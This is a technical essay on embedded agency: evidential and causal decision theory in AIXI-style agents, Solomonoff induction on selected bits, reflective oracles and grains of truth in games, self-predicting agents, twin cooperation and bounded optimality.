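- The action-evidential agent learns nothing about its health from skipping the doctor. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 2/5 and to meet a kitten with probability 3/5. If it then leaves the kitten alone, its chance of being infected falls to 1/21. The plan is worth 2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × 1/21 × (−10) ≈ −4.29, so it pays the doctor.
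- The policy-evidential agent counts its future restraint as evidence from the start, which lowers its chance of falling ill at once to 10/31. The plan is worth 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × 1/21 × (−10) ≈ −3.55, so it stays at home.

The causal agent would pet the kitten, but it goes to the doctor because it values skipping the visit at −4.4. The policy-evidential agent seems to make the worst mistake. It turns down a treatment worth its price because of how it would act toward a kitten it hasn't met.

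In *Newcomb with looking*, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the box is full in half of all cases.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
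| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The policy-evidential agent values looking and then taking one box as highly as not looking. But it would not carry out this plan, because once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Everitt and colleagues only allow policies that the agent will still want to follow at every later step, so both evidential agents refuse to look. Based on the table, the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing inside the box. The causal agent doesn't mind looking, since it takes both boxes either way.

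CDT costs the agent money in *Newcomb with precommitment*. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that obliges it to pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and the penalty then makes taking one box worth $1,000 more than taking both. A causal agent values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000, so it signs. Both evidential agents refuse, because they would take one box without the contract and expect $990,000.

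Each theory makes its users lose utility in some of these problems, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither is the final answer. They add that neither kind of agent models itself as part of the environment.

Joint AIXI is close to the action-evidential form, since its prediction for step $t$ doesn't depend on what it intends to do later. It could hardly be causal without a further assumption. Everitt and colleagues show that we can merge all the hidden states of a model into one without changing the probability of any history. The evidential agents then choose as before, but the causal agent chooses like the action-evidential one. To apply CDT, we therefore have to specify which uncertainties belong to the hidden state, and $M$ gives only the probabilities of histories. If we assumed that the hidden state is whichever hypothesis is true, a causal agent would use the weights $w_\nu(h)$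 instead of $w_\nu(ha)$, and it would press left in the example with the stingy machine.

Predicting its own actions doesn't solve the anvil problem for joint AIXI either. The agent can represent its own destruction, but it discounts that possibility whenever it imagines acting afterwards. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that dropping an anvil would wreck its computer, after which the left button would move with probability only 0.01. If the anvil is harmless, it expects to press left next with probability 0.5. When it plans to drop the anvil and then press left, it treats the press as evidence that the computer survived. Unless a percept before the press reveals the damage, the probability it assigns to destruction falls from 90% to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.05), or about 15%.

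### An environment that copies the action back

A good agent should at least be able to learn a simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on one of the simplest, in which the action is a 0 or a 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward is a copy of the action. If the agent chooses 1, 0, 0, 1, the history grows like this:

- Bit 1 is the action 1, and bit 2 is the reward 1.
- Bit 3 is the action 0, and bit 4 is the reward 0.
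- Bit 5 is the action 0, and bit 6 is the reward 0.
- Bit 7 is the action 1, and bit 8 is the reward 1.

The odd bits can be anything, and each even bit repeats the one before it. The best policy is to choose 1 every time.

AIXI learns this quickly. Suppose a 20-bit program copies its input. This program predicts every reward correctly whatever the agent does, so AIXI's mixture $\xi$ assigns the full sequence of rewards a probability of at least $2^{-20}$. If each error is measured as the probability $\xi$ did not assign to the correct reward, the errors over AIXI's whole life therefore add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14.

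For joint AIXI, the copying program is not a complete hypothesis, because a complete one must print the odd bits too. If the actions follow no computable rule, no program prints the whole history. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved that Solomonoff induction fails to learn the even bits of some such sequences. They first construct a finite string on which $M$ fails.

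1. Choose a number $n$ and start with an empty string.
2. Run the program that approximates $M$ from below until it gives one of the two possible next bits a total probability above $2^{-n}$.
3. Add the *other* bit to the string and return to step 2.

Each added bit rules out more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the string must stop growing before it reaches $2^n$ bits. When it stops, its two possible continuations have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. But the string itself is fairly probable, because the three steps are a short program and $n$ takes only about $2\log_2 n$ bits to write. For $n = 100$, the string has a probability of around $2^{-13}$, up to a constant factor, and its continuations together have at most $2^{-99}$. Given the string, $M$ therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to no further bit coming, even though the program that printed the string is still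 running, waiting for an estimate that will never rise far enough.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together for larger and larger $n$. Suppose the agent's actions follow the resulting infinite sequence, and the environment copies each action as the reward. At infinitely many steps, programs that stop right after the action hold at least a fixed positive share of the weight, so the probability of the correct reward doesn't converge to 1. If the share were 40%, the correct reward would have probability 0.6 at each of these steps, and ten such steps would multiply the probability of the whole reward sequence by about 0.006.

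Wyeth and Hutter infer that, on these actions, joint AIXI's mixture gives the true sequence of rewards a probability that tends to zero. AIXI's mixture always gives that sequence a probability of at least $2^{-20}$. One mixture *dominates* another if its probabilities are always at least some fixed fraction of the other's. Results on learning usually rely on this property. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either, because the action-dependent weights should sometimes help with prediction.

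They also describe a mixture that dominates both. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its predictions for percepts, then updates the weights on the percepts alone. The joint hypotheses include $M$ itself and a combination of AIXI's mixture with a simple policy, so the new mixture can't do much worse than either. They think it gives some weight to both CDT and EDT while evaluating them by CDT's standard, but they don't analyse an agent that uses it.

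A failure of prediction like this could also make joint AIXI choose badly. Suppose ten steps remain in the copying environment, and 40% of the probability would go missing after action 1 but none after action 0 or at any later step. If the agent treats missing probability as the chance that all reward ends, it values action 1 at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and action 0 at 9. It would therefore choose 0 and give up a reward, even though the environment would have continued after action 1.

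### Dividing out the missing probability

Even on the bad sequence, $M$ doesn't favour the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct even bit always stays above some positive constant. The trouble comes from the programs that stop, and Solomonoff had a way to remove them, which was to rescale the predictions so that they add up to one:

$$\hat M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}.$$

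If the correct copy has probability 0.6, the wrong one has 0.001 and stopping has the rest, rescaling raises the correct copy's probability to 0.998. Most results about Solomonoff induction hold with or without rescaling, so its effect here was surprising.

Rescaling helps only if the wrong bit has very little weight. To show that it does, Lattimore and colleagues take every program that breaks the copying rule and cut it off at its first violation, which they can detect because the rule is computable. Each one then prints a finite string and stops. As the history grows, the programs that stop this way have negligible weight compared with all programs that print the history so far. The argument works for any computable rule about some of the bits, whatever the other bits are. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that, after rescaling, joint AIXI's mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment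 in its class, whatever actions the agent takes.

The last step of the proof relies on a result that its four authors had shared only privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of it, but their own theorem implies the same convergence. They prove that the squared errors on the bits fixed by a computable pattern have a finite sum. Their bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program that checks the pattern. The bound grows much more slowly for rules like copying, where each label depends only on the latest input, if the rule's running time has a fixed limit. They also think the failure without rescaling occurs for some versions of $M$ but not all.

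An agent that learns this way may still learn more slowly than AIXI. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the plain sum of the errors can grow without limit, though extremely slowly, even when every correct label is 0. The sum stays below a constant with the kind of mixture AIXI uses, which takes the inputs as given.

The positive theorem also doesn't cover random outcomes, so it doesn't apply to the coin machine, whose left button pays with probability 0.8. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether rescaled Solomonoff induction learns random patterns among arbitrary bits, and Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't.

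### Why the agent's own actions cause the trouble

The bad sequence of actions comes from an adversary who tracks $M$ and always chooses the bit to which $M$ assigns the lower probability. Joint AIXI chooses actions for their rewards, so it may never produce such a sequence. In the copying environment, an agent that always chooses 1 creates the history 1111…, which a very short program can print, so Solomonoff induction soon predicts it almost perfectly. To stay on the bad sequence, joint AIXI would have to keep choosing 0 at intervals with no computable pattern, and for no reward. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The negative theorem therefore rules out a guarantee like AIXI's, which holds for all action sequences, but it doesn't prove that joint AIXI fails.

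They consider the worst case because they have no better description of the agent's actions. Once the data include those actions, the learning problem is no longer realizable, because the agent's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce. The agent chooses by comparing values that a program can only approach in the limit, while each hypothesis has to be lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. AIXI avoids this problem by not predicting its own actions, but it faces the same problem if its world contains another AIXI. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, such a world is no longer lower semicomputable, so AIXI has no correct hypothesis about it.

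The agent's hypotheses must be able to describe an agent that uses those same hypotheses. A larger class of ordinary hypotheses wouldn't help by itself, because an agent that reasons with the larger class is also harder to compute. Reflective oracles make this kind of self-description possible. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with such an oracle learns both random and deterministic patterns, even when the remaining bits follow no computable rule.

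## Can an agent and its environment be put on the same level of computability?

Game theorists encountered AIXI's difficulty with equally powerful agents before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, each with a prior over the strategies the others might be using. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another and end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

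This condition is hard to meet because the other players are learners too. A player who believes her opponents' strategies come from a certain set will choose a best response to that belief. If her best response isn't in the set, opponents who reason from the same set have no correct hypothesis about her. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

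### Small sets and the need for an oracle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small set of strategies that works. Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma forever. All but one of the strategies in the set cooperate until a certain step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The remaining strategy defects only if the opponent does. A player who believes that her opponent uses one of these strategies will cooperate until she expects him to defect very soon, and then defect forever. The set works because this behavior is itself one of its strategies.

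The set changes when we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. After a round in which both players defect, it may be worth cooperating once to find out whether the opponent will then cooperate too. None of the strategies in the set does this, so the set no longer contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the opponent is using. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

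Giving every player more computing power doesn't let them all predict one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither run ever finishes. If they could predict each other perfectly, the player about to lose would always switch. A halting oracle would let a player predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent that also has one.

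### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

A *reflective oracle* avoids this regress by sometimes answering at random. A question to the oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$, and it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. Let $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it uses oracle $O$, and let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if, for every question,

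$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1,$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer either way or at random.

The obvious threat is a program that queries its own output and does the opposite. Suppose $T$ queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer is yes. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

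- If $1-q$ is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then $q = 1$ and $T$ never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then $q = 0$ and $T$ always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. A fair coin gives $q = 1/2$, which is consistent.

So the oracle answers this question by tossing a fair coin, and the program outputs 1 half the time. If the program asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, then by the same reasoning the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. The program can't exploit the oracle because it can't predict the next coin toss.

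The oracle also has some freedom when a program may run forever. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.35 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.4 and no for every $p$ above 0.65. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires a single cut-off in between, say 0.5. Anyone can then find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the interval, and can treat $T$ as a program that outputs 1 half the time. Solomonoff's rescaling would have given 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53. Both methods remove the missing probability, so the agent no longer has to decide whether it means death or ignorance.

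Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalised form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. Kakutani's theorem is also a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria, and the two uses are related, as becomes clear when agents use the oracle to choose.

### How an agent chooses with one question

An agent with a reflective oracle does not have to calculate what each action is worth. Suppose it can press left or right, with expected utilities $U(\text{left})$ and $U(\text{right})$ between 0 and 1. It writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

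$$\frac{U(\text{left}) - U(\text{right}) + 1}{2}.$$

To do this, $E$ runs a model of the world once for each action and then tosses a suitably weighted coin. The agent asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and presses left if the oracle answers yes. At the coin machine, $E$ outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the oracle answers yes. If the two actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. A program that approximates AIXI may never settle on an action in such a tie.

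The model of the world can contain other agents that choose in the same way. In Matching Pennies, suppose the second player shows heads with probability $h$. The first player's program $E$ then outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{h - (1-h) + 1}{2} = h,$$

so she shows heads for certain if $h$ is above 1/2 and tails for certain if it is below. The second player wants the opposite, so he would respond to certain heads with tails and to certain tails with heads. Neither case is consistent. Both players must therefore show heads exactly half the time, and the coins they toss are the oracle's answers. This is the contradictory program again, spread over two players.

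Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The agents don't need to be given a list of players, because an opponent is part of the program that describes the world. The agents follow CDT, since each evaluates an action by replacing its own output in the model and leaving the rest of the world unchanged.

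*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies the idea to learning. The predictor's hypotheses include all programs that can use the oracle, and the predictor is itself such a program. A hypothesis can therefore be an environment that consults the predictor and prints whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. Such environments make ordinary Solomonoff induction incomputable. The reflective predictor learns to give each bit the correct probability, 1/2. A reflective AIXI can similarly have hypotheses about worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs.

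### What agents on the same level learn about each other

The existence proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that approaches one in the limit. At stage $k$, it assigns provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps to check whether any answer is already wrong. If none is, it refines the answers and adds another question. Otherwise, it backtracks and tries other answers. Each stage has only finitely many combinations of answers, so the answers at each stage eventually stop changing.

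An agent and its environment can therefore be put on the same level of computability, at least for ideal agents. The environments that a program with this oracle can produce include every computable environment, and all of them are limit computable. This class also contains Solomonoff-style mixtures of its own members, and a program with the same oracle can carry out an optimal policy for any of these mixtures. Agents and environments can then contain one another without either needing more computing power.

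A grain of truth guarantees good predictions but not good choices. Leike and colleagues demonstrate this with two reflective agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second wins the other third but could win them all by playing the opposite of the first's next move. Each predicts its rewards correctly, but a dogmatic prior keeps it from trying anything else.

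As with AIXI, the remedy is to explore. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if the agents don't know at the start that there are other agents.

If the players know the game, they don't need the extra exploration. Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to ordinary Bayesian agents, but Wyeth and colleagues found that the paper had not proved this. They supply the missing strategy class and proof for repeated games with computable payoffs. The result is surprising because a Bayesian agent never has a positive reason to randomise. In Matching Pennies, the players randomise because their two options become exactly equal in value and the oracle breaks the tie.

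This reliance on exact ties is a weak point. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that if small random real numbers disturb the payoffs, the players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other. Ties then have probability zero, so rational players don't randomise, and a player who could predict her opponent would exploit him. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary real numbers can't occur in their setting, since there are only countably many programs, and that the oracle can influence programs that never stop enough to make the values equal. I think this explains why the theorem doesn't apply in their setting, but it is still hard to see why the payoffs of real players should balance so exactly.

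### Agents that predict their own later choices

An agent on the same level as its hypotheses can also predict itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, *Self-AIXI*, in 2023. It has two mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over policies that it might be following. After history $h$ it chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\, V_\xi^\zeta(ha),$$

where $V_\xi^\zeta(ha)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and afterwards acting as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step, but this one has a maximum only at the present step. Practical learning systems do something similar when they search through possible futures and train a model to imitate the results of the search, so that they need less searching later. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely.

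Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's choices approach AIXI's. They assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but gave no class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the class of policies that use a shared reflective oracle.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, merges the two mixtures into one. His *self-reflective AIXI* uses reflective Solomonoff induction to predict the whole history of actions and percepts, and chooses

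$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\!\left[\,\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; ha\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is the joint mixture and $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward at step $i$. Joint AIXI also predicts the whole history, but its actions are harder to compute than its hypotheses. With the oracle, both are on the same level of computability, so the usual learning guarantees apply.

With the oracle, the choice between one joint mixture and two separate ones matters little. Wyeth shows that the joint mixture and the combined pair each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, and nothing similar holds without the oracle. An agent that starts out treating itself as separate from the world can therefore learn that the two are linked, and an agent that starts with a joint mixture can learn that they are separate.

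Self-reflective AIXI plans only one step ahead, which helps with the anvil. When joint AIXI plans to drop the anvil and then press left, it treats the later press as evidence that its computer survived. Self-reflective AIXI does not assume a later press, so if it thinks there is a 90% chance that the anvil would wreck its computer, it uses that 90% when it evaluates the drop. It can also learn from experience that radiation alters its actions, without the extra fix that AIXI needs.

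### Sink or swim

The disadvantage of this kind of planning is that the agent may not trust itself. Wyeth illustrates this with an example he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It can swim very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0.

AIXI assumes that it will swim, so it values jumping at 1. Self-reflective AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it gives swimming a probability of 0.4, it values jumping at only 0.4, stays where it is, and never finds out that it would have swum.

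But the same caution would be wise if the cold water stopped the agent's arms from working 70% of the time.

| | Arms always work | Arms fail 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Jump and try to swim | 1 | 0.3 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that assumes it will carry out its plan jumps in both cases, unless it has already learned about the cold. An agent that gives itself a 40% chance of swimming stays put in both cases. Wyeth sees a trade-off here, since an agent built to trust its plans can't learn that something may interfere with them.

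The answer also depends on whether the agent counts its jump as evidence about what it will do next. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.4 to a policy that jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims, and 0.6 to a policy that jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks. If it ignores what the jump would reveal, it expects to swim with probability 0.4 and stays. If it updates on the jump, the probability of swimming becomes

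$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86,$$

so it jumps. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the Self-AIXI paper leaves out this update, which they consider a mistake. They say that it would turn the agent from an evidential decision theorist into a kind of one-step causal one. Here, the difference between the two theories comes down to a single line in the agent's calculation.

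In July 2025, Wyeth published an argument that tried to show that enough self-knowledge solves this problem. His theorem said that if the true environment is deterministic and the agent is almost certain that it is in that environment and follows its own policy, its choices are nearly optimal. He later marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent does not undervalue actions that its policy avoids, but it may. He thinks that *cooperative oracles*, which are reflective oracles chosen to give their users good outcomes, might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

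Sink or swim shows why. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay, and it is 99% sure that it lives in the real world and will follow this policy. It gives nearly all of the remaining 1% to a hypothesis in which it jumps and then sinks. When the agent considers jumping, it rules out the first hypothesis, which gives jumping a probability of zero. Almost all of the remaining weight is on sinking, so jumping looks nearly worthless and the agent stays, as it predicted. Raising its confidence to 99.99% would change nothing, since the agent would still rule out that hypothesis when it considers jumping.

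### Twins

Self-prediction is more useful when the world contains agents similar to the one choosing. Meulemans and colleagues build their theory around this case. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have a joint prior over universes, which include the agent itself, so what an agent learns about itself can change its beliefs about others. According to the paper, agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like copies of one AI model, or because they arrived at the same solution to the same task.

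A Solomonoff-style prior favours similarities between an agent and its environment. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. If a universe's program describes a second agent independently, the second has about a $2^{-1000}$ chance of being identical to the first. But the program can instead reuse the first agent's description, which might take ten extra bits. Reuse raises the prior probability of an identical twin to roughly one in a thousand. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

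To see how this affects cooperation, take a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that the Kimi experiment used.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Let $s$ be the agent's probability that the other player is a twin who will make the same choice. Otherwise the other player cooperates with some probability $c$, whatever the agent does. We assume that the agent's own choice does not change $s$. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects

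$$E(\text{cooperate}) = s + (1-s)(2c-1), \qquad E(\text{defect}) = (1-s)\,2c.$$

The difference is $2s - 1$, so the agent cooperates if it is more than 50% sure that it faces a twin, whatever the value of $c$. A CDT agent holds the other player's choice fixed, so defecting is better by 1 in either column. It defects even if it is certain that it faces an exact copy of itself, and so do the agents that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe.

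With a prior of one in a thousand, the evidential agent defects too, so it needs evidence of similarity before it will cooperate. Suppose it has seen the other player make a series of choices that seemed as unpredictable as coin tosses, and each choice matched its own. Every match doubles the odds that they are twins. After ten matches the odds are about even. After 15 they are about 33 to 1, so $s$ is about 0.97. If $c$ is 1/2, cooperating is now worth 0.97 and defecting 0.03.

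Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best according to its beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are best given how similar the agents really are. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

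Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth provably come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. This result is weaker than one might want, because it allows agents to have false beliefs about actions they never take. For example, two unrelated agents might always cooperate because each wrongly believes that if it defected, the other would turn out to have defected too. Their predictions are correct in every round, and by their own beliefs cooperation is best, since it earns 1 and defection would earn 0. In fact, either could defect and get 2. Here the false belief benefits both agents, but a similar one could just as easily keep them in mutual defection.

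Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give their agents a grain of truth. They also propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is roughly halfway between reflective Solomonoff induction and logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

### Actions the agent is nearly sure it will not take

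Once twin agents have learned to cooperate, what they have learned can undermine their cooperation. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it and its twin will both cooperate. To evaluate defection, it has to consider what else would be true in the remaining 0.1% of cases. In some, both programs choose to defect. In others, radiation flips a bit in the agent's computer, making it defect while its twin cooperates as usual.

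If 80% of these unlikely defections come from flipped bits, defecting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is more than the 1 from cooperating, so the agent defects. Its twin reasons the same way, and both get 0. The agents cooperate only if flipped bits account for less than about half of the cases. An agent that understands that its hardware can fail may therefore be worse at cooperating with its twin than one that doesn't.

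Wyeth raises the general problem when discussing an agent that reads its own source code and becomes sure of what it will do. The agent never has to divide by zero, because reflective Solomonoff induction gives every finite history a positive probability. But Wyeth leaves open what happens as the probability of an action approaches zero. Everitt and colleagues also required every action to have a positive probability. These examples show that this is not enough, because the agent also needs sensible beliefs about *why* it might take the unlikely action.

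### Which oracle?

More than one oracle satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria, in which both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem implies that there is a reflective oracle for each equilibrium. Drivers who share the first oracle always keep left and never collide. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, one keeps left and the other keeps right, each certain that the other will choose the same side, and they collide.

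The results on learning and equilibrium therefore assume that all the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, except when an agent predicts only itself. They suggest more tentatively that it may also be reasonable for members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. For twins, Wyeth suggests choosing a cooperative oracle, but he has not yet studied what such agents would do.

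An oracle has some freedom in how it answers questions about programs that never stop, and those answers can also encode a great deal of information. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. Only computable distributions are known to be available with every oracle. So even when an agent and its environment are on the same level, what that level contains depends on the oracle.

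No physical agent could consult a reflective oracle either. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an agent could approximate one, but two agents that stop the approximation at different times may hold different answers, as if they had different oracles. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and conclude that a real system predicting other predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

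## What remains of the distinction when computation is limited?

If a computable world contains an agent, a program that simulates the world also computes what the agent does at every step. The agent's policy is therefore computable, so the agent can't be AIXI. The agent also has limited time to think, because the world has carried out only a finite number of operations by any given step, and the agent's thinking accounts for only some of them.

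Every agent inside a computable world is therefore bounded. This worries Wyeth, whose self-reflective AIXI is embedded but has unlimited computing power. If no computable world can contain such an agent, he risks constructing a "theory of nothing". One could treat the unbounded agent as the limit of bounded agents with increasing computing power, but he warns that the limit may depend on how the agent's power grows relative to the rest of its world.

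In Matching Pennies, giving both players more computing time need not bring their results closer to those of players with a reflective oracle, who would each win half the time. Suppose two deterministic programs know each other's source code, and the first has $n$ steps to choose while the second has $100n$. The second can run the first to the end, see its move and win every round, however large $n$ is. If we swap the time limits, the first wins every round instead. The result depends on which player has more time, even as both limits grow without bound.

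Wyeth studies unbounded embedded agents anyway, because some problems of embeddedness have little to do with computing power. For example, radiation can flip a bit in a fast computer as well as in a slow one. But he no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how to use limited resources. An agent with AIXI's power would have no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so studying it won't show when an ordinary agent should use them. He suggests that a complete theory would have to be something like an optimal program for every size of machine.

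### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define this standard for a single machine. They compare four kinds of rationality.

- A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, as if calculation took no time.
- A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think. A chess program of this kind may take $10^{50}$ times too long to move.
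- An agent with *metalevel rationality* chooses the most worthwhile calculation before each action. Choosing it also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem.
- A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

If $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with a probability for each, the bounded-optimal program is

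$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $V$ is the average utility of everything that happens when $M$ runs the program $l$, including what happens while $l$ is still computing. A chess program that runs out of time loses, even if it was about to find a winning move. The maximum is over programs, so the standard never requires an action that no program could have found in time. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, so at least one of them must be best.

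Suppose the coin machine runs for 60 seconds. One button pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3, but the designer doesn't know which is which. She considers three programs. One calculates exactly and needs 10 seconds before each press. The other two, the repeat-or-switch policy and a program that always presses left, need only one second.

| Program | Left is better | Right is better | Average at 50:50 | Average at 90:10 |
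|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | at most 4.8 | at most 4.8 | at most 4.8 | at most 4.8 |
| Repeat or switch | 41.2 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Always left | 48 | 18 | 33 | 45 |

Exact calculation leaves time for only six presses, so it does much worse than the repeat-or-switch policy even if it never presses the wrong button. To catch up, it would have to take less than about 1.17 seconds per press. Which of the three programs is best also depends on what the designer expects. If she is more than 77% sure that the left button is better, she should install the program that always presses it.

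Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who considers bounded optimality the right goal for designing agents, identifies two critical open questions. The first is which problems we should expect the agent to face, since the best program depends on them. The second is how to find that program, since the search is usually intractable. Under bounded optimality, the agent doesn't have to choose its own way of thinking, but the designer, whose computation is also limited, still has to choose one for it.

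Russell and Subramanian find the best program in a simple case, an automated mail sorter that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. The sorter runs a sequence of rules, and when time is up it follows the best rule that has finished. In one of their examples, the rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and following them is worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first 10 seconds. Used alone, the 7-second rule finishes in time for 30% of letters and is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second rule gives worse answers but finishes in time for half of the letters, so it is worth 0.25 on average. Running all three in order is also worth 0.25.

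For harder cases they propose a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets it if speeding up its machine by some constant factor would let it do as well as the best program on large enough problems.

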